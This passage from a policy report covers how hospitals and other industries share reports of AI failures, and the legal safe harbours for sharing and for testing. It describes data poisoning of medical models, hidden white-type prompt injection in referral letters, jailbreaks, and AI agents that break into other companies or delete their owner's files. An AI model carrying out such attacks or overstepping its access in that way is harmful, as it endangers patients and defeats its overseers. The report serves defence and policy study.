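According to Epic, more than 100 organisations still used the first version in August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second. Michigan's results had been public for four years by then, so secrecy about the first version's accuracy does not explain why so many organisations still used it. Some may have had good reasons to keep it, since it reached an AUC of 0.84 at one of the four health systems. Others may have been waiting for a software upgrade or may never have read the study.

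Secrecy better explains the early years. Hospitals were using the model from 2018 but could not read Michigan's independent evaluation until 2021. Another hospital may have run the same test in 2019, been disappointed and kept the result to itself. Published studies can't rule this out or show how often it happened. Wong and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees as their source for the supplier's figures on the second version, an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86.

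### Comparing results without sharing patients

Privacy law is a common reason for not comparing hospitals' records. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, allows a hospital to give identifiable records to a supplier or patient safety organisation (PSO) that works for it under a suitable agreement. The hospital generally can't send them to the IT department of another hospital that has never treated the patient. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has stricter rules for health data than for other personal data, and permits sharing it only under a short list of exceptions.

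For the white type, one letter about an invented patient is enough to show the fault. A sepsis model's poor accuracy shows up only across the private records of thousands of real patients, but health systems can detect it without sharing those records with each other. The four in the study by Wong and colleagues each ran the same analysis on their own records, then combined the results.

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) argue that privacy rules can also hide attacks. In data poisoning, someone slips altered examples into a model's training data. A radiology model might learn to overlook tumours in one group of patients but do well on everyone else. Each hospital sees only a few such patients, so the errors appear to be chance.

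Suppose a tool normally misses 10% of cases of a rare tumour, and a poisoned version misses 30%. A hospital with ten cases a year would expect one miss from the normal tool and three from the poisoned one. But about 7% of hospitals using the normal tool would have three or more misses in a year by chance, so three misses at one hospital are weak evidence of poisoning. Fifty such hospitals would have 500 cases in total, and would expect 50 misses from the normal tool and 150 from the poisoned one. Chance could not plausibly explain that difference. To detect it, each hospital would only have to share its number of cases and its number of misses.

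Other attacks are harder to find with simple counts. In one of Abtahi and colleagues' scenarios, an attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics with scripted symptoms over 12 to 18 months. AI note-takers write up the visits, and the health system later trains its other models on those notes. To spot the pattern, someone would have to connect visits by different patients. Both HIPAA and the GDPR can permit that analysis. Abtahi and colleagues call the obstacles operational hurdles and write that most institutions avoid such analysis on a large scale because they worry about breaking the rules.

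Abtahi and colleagues argue reasonably that privacy rules could delay the detection of attacks, but their paper contains no case in which this happened. All eight of its hospital scenarios are hypothetical. They rate their confidence in five of them as medium and in the other three, including the scripted patients, as low. Nobody has timed a real case, but their expert judgement is that hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months to detect an attack, and sometimes years.

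The evidence that poisoning works comes from laboratories. Abtahi and colleagues drew on 41 studies, in which 100 to 500 poisoned examples were often enough to make an attack succeed at least 60% of the time. Many of the image experiments used standard collections of everyday pictures, and only some used medical scans. Their main finding, that success depended on the number of poisoned examples regardless of the dataset's size, still matters to hospitals, because 250 bad images among a million could be enough.

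Few attacks on the AI tools that hospitals use for patient care have been documented, and the eight scenarios add none. Criminals often attack hospitals, but usually by locking ordinary computers for ransom. Attacks on the AI tools may be rare, or hospitals may not notice them. The inspector general's figures on ordinary harm make the second possibility hard to dismiss.

There is good evidence of performance failures in hospital AI, however, and these give hospitals a reason to compare results even if they don't suspect an attack. Counting cases and misses would reveal a radiology model that often missed a particular type of tumour, whether it had been poisoned or was simply bad at finding them. Determining the cause would require examining the training data, which the supplier of a commercial product usually holds.

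## What happened when other industries began to share

Hospitals have hardly begun to share reports of AI failures, so their experience can't show whether sharing prevents repeats. Other industries have shared reports of their own failures for decades. For each of them, we need to know whether organisations repeated fewer failures after they began sharing, and what the evidence is.

### The near miss before the TWA crash

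On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance on the way into Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), United told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

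Few repeat incidents are this clear. United knew the cause in time, and the pilots who needed the warning were easy to identify, because they were the ones flying into Dulles. Nothing in NASA's account suggests that United was protecting a trade secret or worrying about lawsuits. It had nowhere to send the warning. (The TWA crew might still have missed it or forgotten it.)

### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

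The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in May 1975, but pilots had little reason to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA recognised this and asked NASA to collect the reports instead, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), funded by the FAA, opened in April 1976.

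NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic, flight attendant or anyone else involved in a flight describes what went wrong. The reporter's name and address go on a separate strip at the top of the form.
2. Two analysts, who have worked in aviation themselves, read the report within five working days.
3. If they see a hazard, NASA sends an alert without names to whoever could fix it, such as an airport or an FAA office.
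4. Analysts group reports about the same event and choose some for closer study. They may telephone the reporter with questions.
5. NASA sends the strip back to the reporter, removes other identifying details and destroys the original.
6. The anonymous account goes into a public database.

The FAA limits its enforcement against people who send reports. It may not use a report in enforcement unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If it learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or licence suspension under four conditions. The violation must not have been deliberate, and it must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the person in violation in the previous five years. The person must also have reported to NASA within ten days, and can use the returned strip to prove it.

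The system therefore mostly collects near misses. If it had existed then, it would have protected the United crew, but not the TWA crew, even if they had survived.

NASA can't order anyone to act on an alert. When it warned Los Angeles airport about confusing taxiway markings in 2023, though, the airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it. Another alert that year said that pilots' and controllers' charts showed different directions for a holding pattern, the loop a plane flies while it waits to land. The FAA arranged a correction.

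### Fifty years of reports and no control group

ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first and now usually receives more than 10,000. By April 2026, NASA had collected over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. NASA can still use the other reports in the database, the monthly newsletter and research studies, but staff time limits how much it gets out of them. A former director told InvestigateWest that her team fully processed only 20% of reports and that funding had been flat since 1997.

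The growth in reports could reflect more flights, more mistakes or more trust in the system, so it doesn't show whether flying became safer or more dangerous. *Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021) quotes Charlie Billings, who argued that the value of the reports lies in studying them carefully, not counting them.

The best evidence that ASRS works is therefore a set of individual repairs like the painted X, where one can trace a report to an alert and then to a fix. But one can't tell whether a plane would otherwise have taken the wrong turn, or whether somebody at the airport would have noticed the problem a month later. NASA also picks the success stories itself, though it admits that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable".

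Airliners crash much less often than they did in the 1970s, but ASRS can't account for all of the improvement. Airlines also installed alarms that warn pilots of rising ground, and bought more reliable engines and better simulators. NASA says ASRS reports contributed to other improvements, namely collision-avoidance systems, new ways of training crews to work together, and a 1981 rule against distractions in the cockpit at critical moments. This makes it even harder to isolate the effect of reporting. ASRS also opened to the whole country at once, so there are no similar US airlines without it to use as a comparison.

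According to AVweb's *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025*, the most serious cases of planes or vehicles getting in each other's way on US runways rose from nine to about 13 in a year. Numbers this small can easily rise by four through chance, so the increase doesn't show that ASRS has stopped working. But the US transport department's inspector general found that the FAA had no integrated way of analysing its data on these events, so the agency may not have learned all it could from fifty years of reports.

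Aviation seems to be good at getting people to report incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. Hospitals capture much less of the harm to their patients. However, a bird strike is easier to notice than a drug reaction missing from an AI-drafted note, because the bird usually leaves a mark on the plane and the note looks normal.

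NASA also runs a system modelled on ASRS for US railroads. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railroad companies took part, and that some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. The system has the same neutral operator as ASRS and a similar promise of confidentiality, so these features alone can't be enough to make companies join.

### Breach notification laws and identity theft

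California was the first US state to require companies to tell people when somebody had stolen their personal data, and 44 other states had followed by the end of 2009. Because the states did so in different years, researchers could get closer to an experiment by comparing states that already had a law with states that didn't.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, estimated the laws' effect using identity theft complaints made to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, from 2002 to 2009. They found that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by 6.1% on average. A manuscript version of the paper puts the reduction at 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7% to 9.8%. In that version, the researchers used half-yearly data from 50 states, 800 observations in all, and accounted for lasting differences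 between states, national trends, and changes in factors such as unemployment and other kinds of fraud.

The result is rather fragile. When the researchers used complaints per 100,000 people instead of percentage changes, the reduction was about 4% and only marginally significant. In another test, the reduction appeared a year after a law took effect but not after six or eighteen months. States with stricter laws did no better than the others.

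Another problem is that the 5.7% reduction is measured against identity theft from all causes, including stolen wallets, which a breach law can't prevent. If about 35% of identity theft came from companies, as one survey suggested, the laws would have had to reduce that part by about 16% to bring the total down by that much. This seems like a large effect for letters that many people ignored. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected used the free credit monitoring they were offered.

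Later studies disagree. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) compares each state with a weighted average of other states that had similar trends before the law. Basic notification laws reduced identity theft reports by 3–5%, and laws that also required companies to tell a state regulator reduced them by about 10%. Reports rose by about 5% in states that made companies disclose even low-risk breaches. Perhaps people stopped reading the notification letters, or perhaps more letters led more people to file reports.

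Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no fall in the number or size of breaches, and no fall in misuse of the data over the longer term. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, however, reports significantly fewer breaches at firms after the laws took effect. Romanosky and colleagues point out that the laws themselves bring more breaches to light, so a real fall could look like no change. This weakens Greenwood and Vaaler's null result for breaches, but not their finding on misuse, and makes the fall measured in the other study harder to dismiss.

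All these studies concern laws that require a company to tell its customers that their data were stolen. The laws don't require it to tell other companies how the thieves got in, which is the information that would prevent a repeat. Even Kesari's 10% may have little to do with shared lessons. A regulator that learns of a breach can investigate the company, and that would give companies a reason to improve their security whether or not they learned from another's breach.

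### Do customers punish honesty?

Breach laws are supposed to work partly through reputation, because companies that expect customers to leave after a breach should spend more on preventing one. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested this on the American hardware chain Home Depot, which lost 56 million card numbers to thieves in 2014. Angry customers could easily switch only where a competitor was nearby, so they compared 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, Home Depot's main competitor, with 114 that were farther away.

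Over the 20 weeks around the disclosure, sales at the two groups of stores didn't diverge. The sales estimate is imprecise and can't rule out a relative fall of about 15%, but the count of visits makes a relative fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The comparison would also miss any customers who stayed away from both groups of stores.

If customers really don't mind breaches much, there is less reason to expect breach laws to improve security, but companies also have less to lose by being honest (a lower c in the ten-firm game). Home Depot's customers were buying timber, however, and patients might react differently to news that a hospital's software had left out a drug reaction.

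### Does disclosure help attackers?

Some people object to disclosure because attackers read the reports too. In the earlier comparison by Arora and colleagues, immediate publication of software flaws led to both faster patches and more attacks. In a 2010 study, Arora and colleagues estimated that publication made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given time. This comparison wasn't randomised either. A finder might go public because the vendor was slow, or might prefer to publish serious flaws that the vendor would have fixed quickly anyway.

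In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared attacks on flaws whose full details became public at once with attacks on flaws under limited disclosure, where the vendor gets time to prepare a fix first. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster, and in an earlier version of the paper they found that it also raised the risk of a first attack. It didn't change the total volume of attacks, so it mainly made them happen sooner. But attack data leave out undetected attacks, so if some attackers were already using a flaw quietly, limited disclosure would look safer than it was.

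When a flaw in ordinary software is published, attackers rush to exploit it and vendors rush to fix it. If an AI flaw has no patch, the vendor's rush may achieve little, but users may still have a workaround. A hospital, for example, can switch off letter imports the same afternoon it is warned. If that warning comes a month before publication, attacks that start after publication will do the hospital little harm.

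Confidential warnings can leak. If fifty hospitals receive one and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 40%. Leaving out the exact text of the attack limits the damage from a leak. The evidence on attackers is therefore a good reason to warn defenders first, although neither study tested whether private warnings help.

### What membership of an exchange can show

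ISACs do pass warnings directly between companies. In 1998 the US government encouraged industries to set them up, and the financial sector started one the next year. Their benefits are hard to judge from outside because members exchange warnings in confidence. The 2002 magazine survey doesn't help much, since it is old and its figure doesn't separate members from non-members.

The number of members is a poor measure of how much they share, since a company can join just to receive warnings. An exchange can still succeed when few members contribute. If 50 of its 1,000 members send all the warnings, the other 950 are free-riding, but they are better protected than before, and this can continue as long as the 50 are willing to do the work. A better measure is how many of the 950 changed something after a warning, and how they fared compared with similar companies outside the exchange.

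Hydari and colleagues cite work by Zhuang and colleagues, who found that firms improved their security after learning about their own vulnerabilities. General warnings might do less, because a bulletin about somebody else's system is easier to ignore.

### Choices that recur across industries

Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine US industries, including nuclear power, dams, pesticides and healthcare. They classified each system by seven features, such as who reports, whether the law requires reporting, who can see the reporter's name and what happens after a report, and found that some choices recurred.

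| Choice | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Separate learning from punishment | NASA collects pilots' reports and the FAA enforces the rules | An industry may need two systems |
| Require reports of serious harm and invite reports of near misses | Airlines must report certain accidents, and pilots can volunteer other events | Minor complaints can swamp the staff |
| Define what to report | Identity theft complaints fell in states that closed a loophole for encrypted data | Under vague rules, carmakers denied that faults were safety defects |
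| Open several channels | The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different jobs | 22 US agencies have at least 45 rules on reporting cyber incidents, some of them duplicates |
| Involve the industry early | The FAA brought it into the design of ASRS | Regulators can get too close to the companies they regulate |

Near misses belong in the table because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A system that accepted only serious cases would have excluded nearly all of these reports.

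Legal protection also came up often. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports. They may not act on that intention, and companies can still turn down a confidential scheme, as the railroads did.

The review is more useful as a source of ideas than as proof, because Wei and Heim deliberately chose industries with robust reporting. A feature that most of them share might be essential or just common, and a comparison with industries where reporting had collapsed would have helped to tell which. The review also leaves out attacks on AI systems by outsiders. It covers an AI note-taker that omits a drug reaction by itself, but probably not one that follows a clinic's hidden instructions.

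### How far the aviation model fits AI

People most often recommend ASRS as the model for AI, but Wei and Heim doubt that it would transfer. AI developers compete hard and have been reluctant to reveal technical details that others may need in order to learn from a failure. Harm from general-purpose AI also occurs in many industries at once. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes depend on labour unions, and the AI industry has hardly any.

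The protection would be harder to copy too. A pilot who reports to NASA mainly fears punishment by the FAA, which can promise not to punish her. A hospital that reports a faulty AI note mainly fears being sued by the patient, and no regulator can rule that out without a change in the law. ASRS also excludes accidents, so a scheme with the same rules would protect a doctor who catches the omission in time, but not one whose patient is injured.

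Alerts work in aviation partly because it is clear who should receive them. There are few aircraft manufacturers, and one national regulator can order changes. The same is partly true of AI's underlying models, since a handful of developers supply them for many products. But a warning about how one AI note-taker handles letters has to reach a small supplier and its customers, and software that only drafts notes may have no safety regulator.

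The public database is the part of aviation's reporting system least suited to AI attacks. A pilot who reads about a confusing taxiway has good reason to avoid it, but a clinic that reads about white type in referral letters might try it. Unlike a fixed hazard such as the mountain near Dulles, attackers also adapt to the fix, for example by switching from white type to black, and then last year's warning is no longer enough.

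Aviation is a much better guide to accidental failures, such as a sepsis model that misses most cases or a note-taker that omits a drug reaction. No attacker gains from reading about these failures, so hospitals could publish reports of them, much as NASA does for aviation, provided they remove patients' details.

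## Legal safe harbours for those who share and those who test

A sharing safe harbour is a rule that shields an organisation from specified liabilities when it passes on its own incident or vulnerability data. A hospital that fears being sued over an AI failure needs a legislature to provide this protection, unlike a pilot, who mainly fears the FAA. A research safe harbour is a promise or law that protects outsiders who test a system in good faith and report what they find.

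Suppose a security researcher tests the note-taker with a letter containing white text and tells the supplier that the attack works. A research safe harbour would stop the supplier from suing her, but wouldn't make it warn its other customers. A sharing safe harbour might encourage that warning, though the researcher would still need the research safe harbour to protect her from a lawsuit.

### What the 2015 Act protects

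In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies a safe harbour for sharing two kinds of information with each other and with the government. The first is a "cyber threat indicator", which the U.S. Code defines as information necessary to describe or identify such things as a security vulnerability, a way of exploiting one, or the harm an incident caused. The second is a "defensive measure", which is anything that detects, prevents or reduces a threat, such as a filter for hidden text. Before sharing, a company must remove personal details that it knows are not directly related to the threat.

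| What the sender fears | What the Act does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A lawsuit over the sharing | Courts must promptly dismiss it | Lawsuits over the incident itself |
| An antitrust claim | Companies may exchange indicators, defensive measures and help with a threat | Price-fixing and similar agreements stay illegal |
| A public-records request | Government agencies can't release what they receive under the Act | The same facts may come out some other way |
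| Losing a trade secret | Giving it to the federal government doesn't waive protection, and the sender can mark it as proprietary | Companies that share with each other have to set their own restrictions |
| Action by a regulator | Agencies can't use the information to regulate the sender's lawful activities | It can inform new cybersecurity rules |

The first row leaves a large gap in the hospital's protection. The U.S. Code bars lawsuits "for the sharing or receipt" of an indicator, so nobody can sue the hospital for sending its warning. But a patient harmed later can still sue over the injury, and the clause doesn't stop her lawyer from using the warning as evidence.

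When a company shares information with the federal government, its protection from lawsuits also depends on the channel it uses. Under the U.S. Code, the normal channel is a Department of Homeland Security system that takes submissions by e-mail, web form or automated feed. There are exceptions for follow-up conversations and for companies talking to their own regulator. A hospital manager who e-mails a friend at another agency might have no protection.

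The Act also leaves existing contracts and trade secret rights in place, so a hospital that has promised to keep the product's performance confidential can't assume that the Act releases it from that promise. Its lawyer could argue that the ban on lawsuits over sharing is broad enough to cover breach of contract, but relying on that argument would be risky.

### Which AI failures the Act covers

Congress wrote the definitions to deal with attacks on computers. A security vulnerability is any attribute of hardware, software or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. A security control protects a system or its data against unauthorised efforts to harm their confidentiality, integrity or availability. The table applies this wording to some AI failures, but these are interpretations that courts need not accept.

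| AI failure | Does the Act cover a warning about it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| White type in a referral letter changes a note | Very likely | An outsider alters the hospital's data without permission |
| A jailbreak gets a chatbot to reveal another customer's data | Very likely | The data were confidential |
| A jailbreak gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon | Doubtful | The user may have broken only the terms of service |
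| An intruder alters a hospital's training data | Very likely | The integrity of stored data suffers |
| A developer collects poisoned pages from the public web | Arguable | The attacker changed only their own pages |
| An agent breaks into another company | Likely | The break-in is unauthorised even if no person ordered it |
| An agent deletes its owner's files using a password it was given | Arguable | The owner allowed the access but not the deletion |
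| A sepsis model misses most cases | No | Nobody attacked anything |

The definition of a threat excludes actions that solely violate consumer terms of service. A jailbreak on a business account would not fall under that exclusion, but the company would still have to show that its safety filter is a "security control". The definition is about protecting computers and data, but a filter that blocks weapon instructions protects the public.

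Accidental failures get the least protection, although hospitals could publish them most safely. When the hospital's doctor spots a missing drug reaction, nobody knows yet whether hidden text caused it or the model made a mistake. Until the IT department finds the cause, the hospital can't tell whether the Act protects its warning. Waiting to find out could delay the warning to other hospitals by a month.

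The renewal that the House of Representatives passed in 2026 would add a definition of AI. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026), the same section deals with the use of AI strictly for cybersecurity purposes. Clearer rules for AI as a defensive tool could be useful, but they wouldn't obviously extend the Act to a bad sepsis model.

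### Participation and lapses

Companies have been slow to use the government's own exchange, Automated Indicator Sharing. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that participation had fallen to its lowest level since 2017. The number of indicators shared through the exchange fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns. The inspector general also blamed the lack of a plan for recruiting and keeping contributors.

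The legal protection didn't change in those years, so it can't explain the fall, but it evidently wasn't enough to stop participants from leaving. These figures leave out what companies shared with each other privately or through ISACs, which the Act also protects, so they are better evidence about one government programme than about the Act as a whole.

In *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein credits the Act with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American telephone networks. The firm writes that cooperation between companies and the FBI helped contain the attackers, and that 80 other countries received information. Useful sharing did happen under the Act, but we can't tell from this case how much would have happened without it.

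Congress accidentally provided a test of that by letting the Act lapse twice, for about six weeks from 30 September 2025, during a government shutdown, and again briefly in early 2026. If companies shared much less during the gaps, legal risk was probably holding them back. The Record wrote that the 2025 lapse left federal officials unaware of the full scope of threats, but Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) said the effect on sharing appeared to have been limited. Neither article gives figures.

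Even good figures would be hard to interpret. The renewal that President Trump signed on 3 February 2026 was retroactive, so companies that shared during the gaps were protected. They couldn't have been sure of that at the time, but some may have expected it and kept sharing, and others may have relied on contracts with their ISAC. The renewal changed only the expiry date, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026), so companies got no new protection for AI.

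A later stopgap moved the date again, and as of 3 December 2026 the Act was due to expire on 11 December. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups had asked Congress for a ten-year extension. The House put one in its defence bill, which passed 216 to 212. The Senate's version has no extension. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, wants any long renewal to include limits on the cybersecurity agency CISA that he says would protect free speech.

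On 3 December the defence bill and another stopgap were both still pending, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026). The stopgap seemed likely to pass, and CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that the White House had suggested one running to 31 March. A stopgap would help the Act only if the same bill extended it, as happened in September. Paul's party loses control of the Senate on 3 January, which could make a long renewal easier.

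Legal protection is weaker when the law providing it might expire every few months. A hospital group that needs a year to negotiate supplier agreements and train staff can't be sure the Act will still be in force when it starts sharing.

### Why lower legal risk may not be enough

In the ten-firm game, cutting the sender's cost from $1 million to $0.3 million did not lead any firm to share if non-contributors also received reports. If only contributors received them, the cut reduced the number of founding firms the exchange needed from seven to three.

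The 2015 Act forbids federal agencies from making a company's access to indicators depend on whether it contributes any. The rule is reasonable, because a small clinic with nothing to report still needs warnings, and companies didn't want a voluntary scheme to become compulsory. But it means the government's programme has to rely on legal protection alone to encourage sharing. A private exchange can still restrict its reports to contributors.

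It is also optimistic to assume that the hospital's cost would fall to $0.3 million. Suppose $0.6 million of its $1 million cost comes from patients' lawsuits, $0.3 million from damage to its reputation, and $0.1 million from the risk of a lawsuit over the sharing itself. The Act removes only the last part, so the cost falls to $0.9 million, and a contributors-only exchange of such hospitals would need six founders instead of seven.

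The split is invented, and a software supplier's might look quite different. A supplier that worries mainly about antitrust claims or losing trade secrets to a public-records request benefits more from the Act. But a safe harbour has to cover the liability that the sender fears, and the Act does not cover the one that breach lawyers talked about most.

### Proposals written for AI

In June 2026, Bob Latta, a Republican congressman from Ohio, proposed an antitrust exemption for organisations that exchange information about serious AI risks (Latta, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). The exemption covers risks such as help with biological weapons, disruption of critical infrastructure, and AI that evades the people responsible for controlling it. It also covers stolen models and manipulated training data, but only if they create a substantial risk of such harm or benefit certain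 foreign countries.

The amendment would therefore protect an exchange about a jailbreak that produces weapon instructions, which the 2015 Act may not protect. It would probably also cover exchanges about agents that escape their tests. A sepsis model that works badly in one county would be too small a problem to be covered, and so would the hospital's white type unless it threatened public health on a national scale.

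A second part of the exemption would let companies agree to delay or limit an AI system to reduce these risks, provided they first notify the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission in writing. This would reduce the antitrust risk for suppliers that agree to withdraw a feature none of them can fix.

The protection has limits. The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a company could still be sued and would have to prove that it acted in good faith and exclusively for a permitted purpose. "Exclusively" allows only an insubstantial amount of other use. Recipients would need internal controls to keep the information from, for example, their sales teams. The Attorney General or the Federal Trade Commission could also ask a court to stop an exchange that they considered anticompetitive.

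It is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment, which appears to belong to the defence bill. MeriTalk and The Record don't mention it in their accounts of that bill, but neither lists every provision. The amendment addresses one of the smaller obstacles, since Irregular told several competing AI developers about the same fault in July 2026 without such an exemption. The second part might make more difference, because under current law few companies would openly agree with a competitor to delay a product.

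CNA reported that on 12 November members of the White House's AI task force discussed broader protection, considering ways for operators of critical infrastructure to disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. Hospitals count as critical infrastructure, so the idea could help with lawsuits, which the 2015 Act doesn't address. But this was only a discussion, and "legal consequences" might mean a regulator's fine, a patient's claim or both.

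Another approach is to give legal protection to an investigation's findings instead of the company's own report. The ROOT CAUSE Act, which House Republicans introduced in November with a Democratic co-sponsor, would set up a board to find the causes of major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the board would have no enforcement powers, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on its findings. The board would tell other organisations what went wrong even if the victim preferred not to. But it would need a majority vote to open each investigation, so it would be unlikely to look at a near miss in one hospital.

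Newer programmes also depend on the 2015 Act. Gold Eagle is a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI tools have found. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) quotes industry groups saying that the programme is fundamentally at risk without the Act. Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) advises companies to check whether the Act covers what they do under Gold Eagle, and to consider contracts where it might not. Most of the vulnerabilities Gold Eagle handles are in ordinary software, so they fit the Act's definitions better than many flaws in AI systems do.

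California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have given AI developers a defence against some injury claims if an approved private body had certified their model. This would have rewarded developers for passing an assessment, which they could have done without sharing anything with competitors. Legislators can remove such a defence before a bill passes, so the introduced text doesn't show whether the signed law protects developers from liability.

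### Protection for people who test AI systems

Outside testers risk lawsuits. They also usually break the developer's usage rules when they try to jailbreak a chatbot, and the developer can then end their research by closing their accounts. In March 2024, several hundred researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing and a technical one that would protect testers' accounts.

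*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors, developed the idea. It proposed (1) standard reports and rules of conduct for testers, (2) disclosure programmes that cover a wide range of AI flaws and include a legal safe harbour, and (3) a shared system for passing reports to every affected developer. FLARE-AI supplies parts of the first and third, but only the companies or a legislature can grant the safe harbour.

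In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, published a standard promise for AI testing. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith research on its AI systems as authorised and not to take legal action over it. The publication doesn't show how many customers have adopted it. OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to sue people who follow the companies' vulnerability policies, but such promises cover only research that the policies allow, and many vendors' policies exclude jailbreaks.

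A company also cannot make promises about other companies' systems. If the note-taker's supplier invites testing, the developer of the underlying model can still suspend the account that the product uses. The supplier would need the developer's agreement, which a small company might struggle to get.

Legislatures have mostly not addressed safe harbours. Disclose.io, an advocacy project for security researchers, examined ten state bills on advanced AI in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The ten bills impose no liability on researchers, but none contains a safe harbour for authorised research that uses an advanced model.

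That finding concerns only people who use AI models to test other systems. Disclose.io worries that developers with a legal duty to plan for cyberattacks will refuse more security questions, including legitimate ones, though it calls this an inference. AI companies were already refusing such requests before the bills. A researcher who tests an AI model itself would instead need a law or promise that covers attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

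Connecticut comes closest to helping testers, because its definition of a cyberattack covers only access that is unauthorised or goes beyond what the owner granted. A test done with the owner's permission therefore doesn't count. Disclose.io recommends this wording to other states, but points out that it doesn't stop a developer from treating the test as misuse.

Since 2022, federal prosecutors have had instructions not to charge people under the main US anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. This gives testers some reassurance, but companies can still sue them, and research on a model's safety may not count as security research.

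### Does immunity make companies careless?

The main objection to safe harbours for sharing is that companies prevent harm because they may have to pay for it. Suppose the note-taker's supplier can prevent a failure for $0.4 million, and would otherwise have a 50% chance of owing injured patients $1 million. Prevention is cheaper than the expected $0.5 million in claims. If a safe harbour cancels the claims of patients whose supplier reports the failure, the supplier saves money by skipping prevention and reporting the failure afterwards, so more patients are injured and none are compensated.

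This objection barely applies to the 2015 Act, which protects the act of sharing but still allows claims over the incident itself. It is much stronger against a law that would free infrastructure operators from all legal consequences. But the Act does little for the hospital because its protection is so narrow, so anyone who wants a stronger incentive to share has to decide how far to weaken the incentive to prevent harm.

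One compromise is to keep the company liable but stop lawyers from using its report as evidence, as US law does for hospitals' reports to patient safety organisations. A patient can still sue, but she cannot use the hospital's own explanation of what went wrong, which could be her best evidence. Sometimes she loses nothing, because without the protection the hospital's lawyers would have told it not to write the explanation. But if the hospital would have written it anyway, the law makes her case harder to win for no benefit.

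Legislators can also attach conditions to this protection. A company might keep it only if it warns affected customers within a few days, tells injured patients, and repairs the flaw or contains it by a deadline. Containment, such as switching off letter imports, has to count because many AI flaws have no patch. The law could refuse protection to a company that knew about the flaw earlier and did nothing. The FAA attaches similar conditions to its waiver for pilots.

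Conditions make the protection less certain, though. The hospital can't be sure when it sends its warning that a judge will later agree it acted promptly. If the deadline runs from the day a company discovers the flaw, a company can avoid the deadline by not looking for flaws. Counting from the day the company should have noticed the flaw would fix that, but lawyers would then argue about what a reasonable hospital would notice in a smooth-looking note.

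I expect the best safe harbour would be fairly narrow. It would remove liability for sending a warning and limit the warning's use as evidence, but keep full liability for the harm itself.

A similar objection to research safe harbours is that a criminal could claim to be a researcher after being caught. The usual answer is to require testers to use their own accounts, stop as soon as they reach other people's data, and report what they found. These rules matter more now that testers use agents, which may not stop when the tester would. When a researcher's AI tool broke into WorkOS in October, no promise from the tool's maker could have authorised the intrusion, because the maker didn't own the systems or the data.

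## Reporting duties and shared exchanges for AI incidents

A safe harbour protects organisations that share a failure but does not require them to share it. Some laws therefore require AI developers and software makers to report certain events to an authority. Companies and government agencies have also set up or proposed exchanges where organisations can report failures voluntarily.

A report prevents rediscovery only if the lesson reaches others with the same problem, so the last column of the table matters most. If the note-taker's supplier tells a regulator about the white type and the regulator files the report without sharing it, the next hospital is no better off.

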